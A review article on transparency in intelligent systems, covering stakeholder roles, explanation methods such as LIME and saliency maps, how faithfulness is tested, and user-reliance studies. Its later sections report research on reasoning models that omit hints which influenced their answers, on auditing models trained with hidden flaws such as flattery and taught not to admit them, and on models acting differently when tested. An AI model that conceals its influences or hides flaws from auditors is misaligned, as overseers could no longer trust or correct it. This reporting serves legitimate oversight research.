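# Benefits and dangers of transparency in intelligent systems for developers, users, deployers, experts and society

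## What does transparency mean, and who wants it?

Transparency in an intelligent system means providing information about how the system works, what it does, or why it reached a particular result. These systems range from simple scoring rules for loans to driverless cars and chatbots. Most writers of ethical guidelines for such systems call for transparency. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a draft engineering standard, cites a survey that found the principle in 73 of 84 sets of guidelines, more often than any other.

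Demand for transparency has grown along with machine learning. In older software, a programmer wrote the rules, so someone could in principle read the code and work out how it produced a result. In machine learning, developers supply data and the computer derives the rules from patterns in it. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, points out that developers can quickly stop understanding how such a system works, even as others use it to decide who gets a job interview, a loan or parole.

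The word "transparency" sounds favourable, which can make it harder to think about clearly. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, trace this to the common metaphor of seeing as knowing, which makes transparency sound good before anyone has settled what should be visible and to whom. The word also has two nearly opposite senses, which Andrada, Clowes and Smart separate in *Varieties of Transparency*. Philosophers of technology call a tool transparent when its user stops noticing it and attends only to the task, as a driver does with a good satnav. People who call for transparent AI want to see into the system. The second sense matters for oversight, because a driver can use a satnav effortlessly with no idea how it picks a route.

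### Honesty and accountability

In *Transparency* (2019), the machine-learning researcher Adrian Weller distinguishes transparency, which means providing information, from honesty, which means that the information is accurate. For example, a lender can send its customers pages of inaccurate explanation or a single accurate line.

Other definitions require honesty. For Winfield and colleagues, information counts as transparency only if it is honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form meaningful to the recipient. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) sets a similar ideal, in which "honest" means true, as complete as necessary and free of any intent to deceive. Requiring honesty makes sense for a standard, since engineers need a target worth complying with, but it is less helpful for weighing dangers. If a false explanation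 is by definition not transparency, the harm it does cannot count against transparency, even though the person who receives it usually cannot tell it from a true one. The wider definition includes false explanations.

Accountability is also distinct from transparency. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Information helps the forum ask better questions, but it does little for accountability where no forum exists. For example, a lender can post its scoring rules on a website without anyone being obliged to answer a customer's letter. Walmsley argues that a person can also challenge a decision as mistaken or unfair without knowing exactly how the system reached it.

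Explainability is narrower than transparency. In the draft standard, it covers the part of a system's workings that is accessible to non-experts. Transparency also includes where the data came from, what the system is for and how well it performs. Larsson and Heintz mention a report on "algorithmic transparency" that listed seven things to address, only one of which was the algorithm.

### The people involved

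The *developer* is the person or organisation that builds the system. The *deployer* puts it into use with customers, staff or the public. The *user* operates it or receives its output. In Weller's example, hired developers build a recommendation system, Amazon deploys it, and a shopper uses it.

A fourth role is the *decision subject*, the person about whom the system decides. This role is easy to overlook because the decision subject may never use the system. For example, judges in several US states consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. The judge is the user and the prisoner is the decision subject, and they need different things from an explanation. An *expert* examines the system from outside, as an auditor, regulator, accident investigator, court expert or researcher. *Society* is everyone else with a stake in how such systems operate,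 including people who only pass a delivery robot on the pavement.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. A bank that writes its own scoring software is both developer and deployer. The European Union's AI Act gives separate duties to "providers", who are roughly the developers, and to deployers, but Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, observe that the boundary is rarely clear, because organisations adapt systems after delivery. Winfield and colleagues divide experts into safety certifiers, who want evidence of testing before release; accident investigators, who want a record of the events before a crash; and lawyers and expert witnesses, who may also want to know how well the manufacturer manages quality. Their draft scores a system from 0 to 5 for each group separately, so a robot can score well for its owner and badly for an investigator.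 The international standards body ISO took a related approach in its *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), which sorts information by its relevance to different stakeholders' objectives.

### An invented loan refusal

A small invented example makes the roles concrete. A lender scores each applicant with this formula and approves the loan at 60 points or more:

score = income in thousands of euros + 5 × years in the current job − 10 × payments missed in the last two years

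One applicant earns 38 thousand euros, has spent 4 years in the current job and has missed 1 payment. The score is 38 + 20 − 10 = 48, and the lender refuses the loan.

The developer, a software firm, would want to know whether people who score 48 actually fail to repay, and whether the three weights are right. The deployer, here the lender, would want to know whether the cut-off keeps losses down and whether it could defend the refusal to a regulator. The user, the loan officer, needs to judge whether to follow the score or review the case further. The applicant, as decision subject, would ask which facts counted against the application, whether they are correct, and what would have changed the decision. An auditor would ask for the recorded inputs, the version of the formula in force that day, and the lender's rates of wrongful refusal for different groups. Society would want to know whether,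 across many decisions, giving five points for every year in a job shuts out young people or parents returning to work.

The formula explains why the score was 48, but not why the cut-off is 60, which depends on how much risk the lender's managers chose to accept. Brännström and colleagues build this distinction into their proposed definition of transparency: a system, including the human process around the software, is transparent to a role to the degree that the role's legitimate questions have answers in the system's structure. Where the structure holds no answer, even a well-worded explanation is at best an approximation. They leave aside whether the recipient would understand the answer, which is a large omission for a loan applicant. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) gives more weight to the recipient and counts transparency as meaningful only if it connects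 to people's lives and supports the possibility of action.

### Eight purposes

People in these roles want information for different purposes. *Challenges for Transparency*, a 2017 workshop paper by Weller, is the best-known attempt to list them. It sets out eight types and goals of transparency, which the 2019 revision kept unchanged. The list relies on a distinction between the *audience* of an explanation, the person it addresses, and the *beneficiary*, the person whose interests it serves. Weller explicitly names a beneficiary only for types 7 and 8; for the others, the last column gives the beneficiary implied by the stated purpose.

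| Type | Purpose | Audience | Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | See what works well or badly, in order to debug or improve the system | Developer | Developer, and later users |
| 2 | Get a sense of what the system does and why, predict what it might do in new circumstances, and build trust | User | User |
| 3 | Understand the system's strengths and limits and overcome fear of the unknown | Society | Society |
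| 4 | Learn why one decision came out as it did, check it and challenge it | User or decision subject | The same person |
| 5 | Audit a decision trail in detail, above all after something goes wrong | Expert, such as a regulator | People harmed, and society |
| 6 | Monitor and test for safety standards | Not named; in practice, safety testers | People exposed to the system |
| 7 | Make the user comfortable with a result, so that they keep using the system | User | Deployer |
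| 8 | Lead the user into some action, such as a purchase | User | Deployer |

Weller holds that types 1 to 6 broadly benefit society provided that the explanations are *faithful*, meaning that they convey a true understanding and hide no important detail, much as a witness swears to tell the whole truth. This condition matters because in each case the audience will act on what it learns. Given a wrong explanation, a developer repairs the wrong part and a rejected applicant contests the wrong fact. Weller calls testing for faithfulness an open problem, and adds that a more faithful explanation may be harder to understand.

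Explanations meant to comfort or steer users are suspect because the deployer succeeds if users stay or buy, and an explanation can have that effect without being true or even having any content. In an experiment that Weller cites, people queuing at a photocopier let someone go ahead of them almost as readily for an empty reason as for a real one. Even true explanations can be suspect, because a deployer can usually choose among many faithful ones and pick the one that best serves its own ends.

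The typology sorts explanations by motive, but the text of an explanation may not reveal its motive. Type 2 includes building the user's trust, and type 7 consists of making the user comfortable. A lender could send its loan officers the same paragraph for either purpose. Mei and colleagues make this point about system-generated explanations, noting that one explanation can serve a deployer who wants to prompt an action and conflict with the aim of a user who wants to find out whether the system deserves trust. A practical way to tell these motives apart is to ask whether the deployer would also pass on information that ought to lower the user's confidence. An explanation that benefits someone other than its audience, such as the deployer, deserves closer scrutiny but is not necessarily harmful. For example, a shop that explains its recommendation truthfully may sell a customer exactly what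 the customer was looking for.

Weller's favourable verdict on the first six types holds only "broadly", and there are exceptions. People can use a faithful account of the rules to get round them, and such an account can also expose private data. In some road networks, accurate news of an extra route slows every driver down. Weller also warns against treating transparency as a goal in itself. People want driverless cars to be transparent largely because they want them to be safe. If a car passes demanding tests and hardly ever crashes, it may make sense to allow it on the road before anyone fully understands it. The effort needed for complete understanding might save more lives if it went directly into safety.

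### The forms that transparency takes

At its simplest, transparency means telling people that an intelligent system is in use. Walmsley gives the example of the airline Aer Lingus, whose customers on Twitter dealt first with a chatbot that did not identify itself as one unless they asked.

Documentation goes further. A *datasheet* describes how a training dataset was produced and what it is suitable for, a *model card* sets out a model's intended uses and limits, and a *system card* does the same for a larger product. Developers write these documents themselves, and the quality varies. Open code and data let outsiders inspect the system directly. Bulgaria passed a law requiring much of its government software to be open source, on the grounds that taxpayers had paid for it. Weller cautions that a machine-learning system consists of both algorithms and data, and that either alone may reveal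 little.

Logs are records that the system keeps while it runs. They provide *traceability*, the ability to reconstruct how a particular output or action came about. Winfield and colleagues model these logs on an aircraft's flight recorder. In the loan case, a log would hold the three inputs, the formula's version and what the loan officer did next.

An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, such as a short scoring rule or a small decision tree. The invented loan formula is an example, because anyone who can add can check it. Most modern systems are far too complicated for that, so developers turn to *post-hoc* explanations, which a separate method produces for a finished model. Two kinds of post-hoc explanation are common.

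A *feature-importance explanation* is a list or map of how much each input contributed to an output. For the refused applicant, it would list income +38, years in the job +20 and missed payment −10. For a photograph that a classifier has labelled "beagle", it would highlight the part of the picture that most influenced the label. Such maps rest on correlations, and Mei and colleagues consider them useful to experts for debugging but "of dubious honesty" when shown to ordinary users, who may be persuaded to trust a system that does not deserve it.

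A *counterfactual explanation* states which changes to the input would have changed the result. With an income of 50 thousand euros instead of 38 thousand, the applicant would have reached 60 points. With 6.4 years in the job instead of 4, the applicant would also have reached 60. A clean payment record alone would have raised the score only to 58. All three statements are true, but which one the applicant hears will affect what they think they should do next.

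Many language models write out steps of reasoning before they answer, a practice known as *chain of thought*. The text reads like an explanation, and models that produce it get more questions right, but researchers disagree about whether it shows how the model reached its answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short or put errors into it, and the answer often stayed the same. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also cites work suggesting that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. The title of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) states the sceptics' conclusion. The evidence so far suggests that written reasoning gives some indication of how a model reached its answer but is not a reliable record of the process.

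Any of these explanations can be *global*, covering how the whole system behaves, or *local*, covering a single output. Walmsley uses COMPAS to show the difference. A prisoner may ask why the program gave a risk score of 80% on this occasion, which calls for a local explanation, or how it weighs answers about family against answers about housing, which calls for a global one. Someone who has the loan formula can work out the local explanation by arithmetic, but an applicant who learns only that a missed payment hurt the score cannot recover the formula. Lenders may prefer this, since a rival would need the full formula to copy the system.

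### What people say they want

In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) asked 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on policy what matters to them when they use AI. The groups agreed more than their different roles and purposes might suggest, and all three put accuracy and the protection of personal data at the top. Builders cared more than users about understanding how a system works, and policymakers cared more than the others about knowing that a text or image came from AI.

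The groups differed much more in their experience of current transparency practice. About half of builders (53%) and policymakers (49%) said it reflects their needs very well, but only 28% of users did. Among builders, 76% were familiar with model cards, compared with 32% of users. Users' preferences also depended on the situation. For a low-stakes question, 12% put a statement of the system's limits among the three most useful features, compared with 44% for a question about health.

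These figures measure what people believe is available, and some features may exist where users have never looked. The policy group was small, and the researchers recruited it largely through acquaintances. The survey also had no group for the refused applicant, who did not choose the system and cannot switch to another. Even so, it suggests that publishing more documents will not serve everyone, because existing documents mainly reach people who know how to read them.

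Each role's hopes for transparency come with a danger:

| Role | Hoped-for benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Finding and fixing faults | A convincing but unfaithful explanation hides the fault |
| User | Knowing when to rely on the system | Overreliance: accepting an output when it is wrong |
| Decision subject | Correcting errors and contesting the decision | An explanation that offers no real way to act |
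| Deployer | Choosing, running and defending the system | Reassurance that slides into manipulation; rivals who copy the model |
| Expert | Auditing the system and establishing who is liable | Access or records too thin to reveal the problem |
| Society | Public oversight and informed debate | Gaming of the rules, loss of privacy, and accurate information that leaves everyone worse off |

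## What do developers learn from explanations of their own systems?

Developers can act on an explanation more directly than anyone else, because they can change the system. Engineers use explanation tools mainly for debugging, according to earlier research cited in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with people who build news recommenders.

Developers need explanation tools for debugging because a model can have a serious fault and still do well in tests. They often test a model on data from the same source as the training data, so both sets may contain the same misleading cue. As the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains, accuracy then stays high until the model is used on data in which the cue is missing or means something else. Researchers call such a cue *spurious* and the model's reliance on it a *shortcut*.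 An explanation might expose the shortcut before the system goes into use.

### The husky and the wolf

The best-known demonstration is *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced an explanation method called LIME. LIME explains a single prediction by altering the input in many ways and fitting a simple model to the resulting predictions. For a photograph, it hides different combinations of patches, records how the prediction changes, and displays the patches that contributed most.

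The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

They then recruited 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. The students first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. The classifier got eight right, but labelled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Next, the researchers showed the same photographs with LIME's explanations and repeated the questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and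 decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Before the explanations, even the students who mentioned snow also speculated about other patterns. Afterwards they were much more certain.

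However, the conditions were favourable because snow is easy to see, the students knew about spurious cues, and both errors were clues to the answer. Also, no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a classifier to separate online discussions of Christianity from discussions of atheism, using a dataset full of accidental clues such as authors' names. It scored 94.0% on test data from the same source but only 57.3% on websites about the two subjects. A second version, trained after the researchers removed many of the accidental clues, scored 88.6% on the test data and 69.0% on the websites. A developer who went by test accuracy would have chosen the worse model. People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, usually chose the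 better one after comparing explanations of both. Others looked at explanations of the worse model and marked irrelevant words for deletion, and the researchers retrained it without those words. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes of a person's time, the model did much better on the websites.

### Why faithfulness is hard to measure

This kind of debugging works only if the explanation is faithful. If LIME had highlighted the husky's face, the students would have had a reason to trust a classifier that ignored faces.

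Weller illustrates the difficulty with a photograph of a beagle. One explanation method might pick out the head as the decisive part, while another picks out the head and legs. A person might prefer either, but which one is right depends on what the classifier uses. The first explanation is incomplete if the classifier uses the legs, and the second is misleading if it ignores them. Asking people which parts of a beagle matter would not show which explanation is right, because the developer wants to find out where the classifier differs from people.

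Researchers can check explanations of very simple models against the known answer. Ribeiro and his co-authors did this with models limited to ten features per prediction, and LIME recovered more than 90% of the features that mattered. But developers seldom need LIME for models they can already read. For a large neural network, the correct explanation is not known, so researchers have to use indirect tests.

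### Deleting the highlighted inputs

The most common indirect test removes the inputs that the explanation marks as important and measures the effect on the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two versions. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the prediction when the tester removes the top-ranked inputs, which should be large if the explanation is good. *Sufficiency* is the drop when the tester keeps only those inputs, which should be small.

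A tester can "remove" an input in several ways. In the invented loan example, the refused applicant earned 38 thousand euros and scored 48. Replacing the income with zero lowers the score to 10, so income appears to have helped a great deal. Replacing it with the average applicant's income, say 45 thousand, raises the score to 55, so income appears to have hurt. Both results are correct, but the first compares the applicant with someone who earns nothing and the second with a typical applicant.

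*ICE* (2026), a study of explanations for language models, found that faithfulness scores could differ by as much as 44 percentage points depending on how words were removed. In 18 of 56 English set-ups that used deletion, the explanations were "anti-faithful", meaning that the words they highlighted did worse than randomly chosen ones.

Deletion also produces strange inputs. A photograph with a grey square over the dog's head may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester removes the supposedly important inputs throughout the dataset and trains a new model on what remains. If the new model is much less accurate, the inputs carried useful information.

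ROAR has its own weaknesses. If two inputs carry the same information, removing one may have no effect, because the new model can learn from the other. ROAR also tests a retrained model, while the developer wants to understand the original. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) recounts later findings that the shape of the deleted area can reveal the answer. For instance, a dog-shaped hole still suggests a dog. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and a successor designed to fix this problem.

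### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested *saliency maps*, which are feature-importance explanations drawn over an image. They replaced a trained network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change substantially.

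A second test used a new network trained on the same images with their labels shuffled. This network could memorise the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images. If an explanation is the same for this network as for the original, it cannot show how the original connected images with their correct labels.

Two of the simpler methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the test. Two popular ones, guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps however much of the network the researchers randomised. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. Some other methods produced maps in which the outline of a bird was still recognisable after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network. A developer could easily have mistaken such a map for a sensible explanation.

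These tests can rule out a method for a particular task, but passing them does not show that a saliency map is correct. Whether a method fails may also depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the tests on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed.

### Faults that nobody suspects

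The students in the husky experiment had good reason to suspect the snow, but developers more often need to find a cue they have not thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They trained models to rely on a cue by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a slight background blur to the training images of one category. They kept only models that switched to that category more than 85% of the time when the cue appeared.

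When the researchers knew the cue and supplied images containing it, saliency maps usually highlighted the tag and the stripes but largely failed on the blur. They also often highlighted a tag that the model did not use. The full title of *Feature salience* (2026) makes the broader claim that a feature's salience, rather than its usefulness for the task, drives explanations. Without images containing the cue, none of the methods in the 2022 study could reliably reveal a faulty model.

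The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings for the faulty model.

| Explanation shown | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
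| None | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more hesitant, but without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty model. With a warning, only the group whose explanations used named concepts clearly rejected it. Someone has to specify a concept, such as "hospital tag", before this method can measure how much the model depends on it. The results are compatible with the husky study if explanations help people confirm a suspicion more than they help them form one.

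*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the strongest reading of these results, arguing that some methods may detect cues that developers don't already know about. Like the study it responds to, it compares explanations from models with and without the fault. Detecting the fault is harder for a developer who has no version without it for comparison.

More recent work tries to generate the suspicions automatically. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, cut out the moments of sound that best explained a classifier's decisions. Language models that can process audio described each clip, and another language model looked for recurring themes. The themes showed, for example, that a classifier was using laughter to predict applause. A person still has to decide whether a cue is spurious, but doesn't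 have to guess the cue in advance. The researchers tested the approach on datasets with misleading correlations they controlled, so its performance on unplanned faults is less certain.

### Data scientists who trusted the tools too much

Explanations can also mislead developers who misread them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted income from US census data. Each used either a tool that displayed a model simple enough to inspect directly or one that used SHAP, a popular method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

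The researchers set six problems, four of which were faults hidden in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, which made income appear to jump at that age. Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average. Only four of the 11 noticed the false ages, and one noticed that the same type of job appeared under several names. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

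In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the labels so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, which suggests that they paid some attention to the content. But they rated it about as ready for use as the others did, and few in either group voiced suspicion. Across the whole survey, about two thirds rated the model as ready. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores in a chart of a single prediction meant. People with more experience, and those who read the charts more accurately, were less willing to deploy the model. Participants read the charts of the simple model more accurately than those from SHAP.

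The survey predates today's language models, and its participants could not explore the data themselves, but such scores are still hard to read. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who sees a SHAP value of −0.22 for the age of a 43-year-old patient. The doctor might assume that similar patients of about the same age would get similar values, but in some models the values vary widely between such patients. This does not happen with a purely additive model such as the loan formula, where an extra year in the job always adds five points. False confidence also affects people who only use a system. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found that explanations made analysts more confident without improving their performance.

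### Does written reasoning mention what influenced the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, which gives developers another source of explanation. Researchers often test this reasoning by planting a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the procedure. The tester asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks it again, adding that a Stanford professor favours a different, randomly chosen option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, so the tester checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

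Anthropic ran a study of this kind in 2025 on reasoning models including its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the models acknowledged the influence of some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time. The same paper reports a larger follow-up with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The hint appeared in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. A developer who reads only the answers would miss many influences that appear in the reasoning.

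Those two percentages come from a keyword search, which is a crude measure because a model may mention a hint while checking an answer it reached another way. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Under Weller's definition, a faithful explanation leaves out no important detail, so it must mention a decisive hint. Under a looser definition, the steps in the text need only have contributed to the answer. The stricter definition is more useful for debugging, because the missing influence may be the fault the developer is looking for.

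Newer models may explain themselves more faithfully. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models, although it covered only one type of hint. Success with hints may not carry over to ordinary use. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that one training method improved faithfulness by 35 percentage points in hint tests but by only 2 points on more general questions.

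### Looking for planted and natural flaws

Besides reading a model's text, developers can examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. To test whether tools for reading activations are useful, researchers run blind audits, or "auditing games". They train a model to have a hidden flaw, then see whether a tool helps an auditor find the flaw without being told what it is.

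In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. Training had also made each model less likely to admit its behaviour. The auditor was an AI agent, which made ten guesses at the end of each audit and succeeded if one was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second model to write many varied prompts, without looking inside the audited model.

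Tools that read or altered activations had mixed results. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their flaw from documents describing it and had received the milder training against admitting it. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations. One tool reduced overall success to 22.3%. Sometimes a tool produced relevant evidence, but the agent ignored it or could not separate it from noise. A human team might use the same evidence better. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which limits what any audit can establish.

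A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises naturally. Karvonen and colleagues therefore had an AI agent search for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to real user prompts, then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's model Gemma was explaining a short program that produced random whole numbers from 2 to 11. It gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The program called its two inputs "max" and "min", although they did not work as a maximum and a minimum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred only once in 30 attempts, so the names had caused most of the errors.

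The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into a test for three tools that read activations, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games. A second AI agent had to predict whether an edit would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions over reading the conversation alone, and this held for agents from three companies. The tools often identified both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

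The tools might still suggest ideas that a developer would not have had. But a developer with access to the model can usually test an idea directly by changing the input, as one could test the husky classifier with photographs of wolves on grass. In this study, a full investigation of one behaviour cost about one to two dollars.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The models improved, even on types of prompt that were not in the training data. A model that could explain the causes of its behaviour in its own words would help a developer who does not know where to look, but training models to do this gave mixed results.

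## Do explanations lead users to trust a system the right amount?

Users usually cannot repair or test a system as developers can, but they have to decide whether to accept its output. To study whether explanations help with this decision, researchers distinguish three concepts. *Trust* is an attitude, such as a loan officer's belief that the scoring software is competent, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. *Reliance* is behaviour, in this case whether the officer follows or overrules the software's recommendation. *Appropriate reliance* means following the recommendation when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

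Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. As an invented example, suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications and the software is right about 80 of them. In each table cell, the first number is for an officer who sees only the software's recommendations, and the second is for one who also sees explanations.

| | Officer follows the software | Officer overrules it |
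|---|---|---|
| Software is right (80 cases) | Appropriate reliance: 72 → 76 | Underreliance: 8 → 4 |
| Software is wrong (20 cases) | Overreliance: 8 → 16 | Appropriate rejection: 12 → 4 |

With explanations, the officer follows the software in 92 cases instead of 80 and might well report trusting it more. But correct decisions fall from 84 to 80, because the explanations are persuasive whether or not the software is right.

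The effect on accuracy depends on how good the software is. Here, explanations raise the share of right recommendations that the officer follows from 90% to 95%, and the share of wrong ones from 40% to 80%. If the software is right in a fraction *a* of cases, the officer's accuracy changes by

0.05*a* − 0.40(1 − *a*)

This is negative when *a* is below about 0.89 and positive when it is above. With software that is right 95% of the time, the same explanations would raise the officer's accuracy from 88.5% to about 91%, even though the officer would catch fewer of the software's errors. An officer who followed every recommendation would reach 95%. Better decisions are therefore weak evidence that users have learned when to trust a system.

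*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to judging reliance in hindsight, by whether the system's advice turned out to be right. Suppose a loan officer follows software's advice to approve two identical applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. By the usual definition, the officer relied on the software appropriately in the first case and inappropriately in the second, even though the applications were the same. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when the user follows the system in cases where it can be expected to do better than the user, which is fairer to the loan officer. The hindsight definition is less of a problem in experiments where each question has a settled answer.

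### Seeing inside a simple model

One way to help users is to show them the model itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot, while others saw only its predictions. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

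People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. In the first experiment, they also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely, which shows why researchers measure trust and reliance separately.

To test whether people would notice a serious mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone, and the predicted price was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not.

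The researchers suspected that the formula's numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth experiment, which had 800 participants, except among people who read a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

The third experiment also measured *weight of advice*, which is how far people move from their own first estimate towards the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the simple visible model as for the complex hidden one.

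The participants were members of the public, and an estate agent might have noticed the extra bathrooms immediately. Although the formula distracted participants, it helped the researchers, who were looking for faults. They read it, saw that it overvalued extra bathrooms, and designed the odd apartment around that flaw.

### Persuasion that looks like help

Many early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87% and the two together 75%. When the AI is much more accurate, anything that persuades people to follow it more often will tend to raise their accuracy, as in the loan example with highly accurate software.

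Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In their studies, 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. One group saw the AI's recommendation and a score for its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

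On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score reached 89%, better than either alone. Adding an explanation of the recommended answer made no significant difference (88%), and explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

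Book reviews were an exception: people who saw explanations did better when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people found its mistakes easy to spot and became warier. The researchers also tried highlighting text they had chosen by hand and adding the case for the opposite answer when the AI was unsure. This did not significantly improve accuracy, but 70% of the people who saw it on beer reviews found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. A company that judged these explanations by user satisfaction would have wrongly concluded that they improved accuracy.

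*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern across 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

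It mattered much more who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same set-up for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
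| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, teaching users more about the task may do more than explaining the AI to help them rely on it the right amount.

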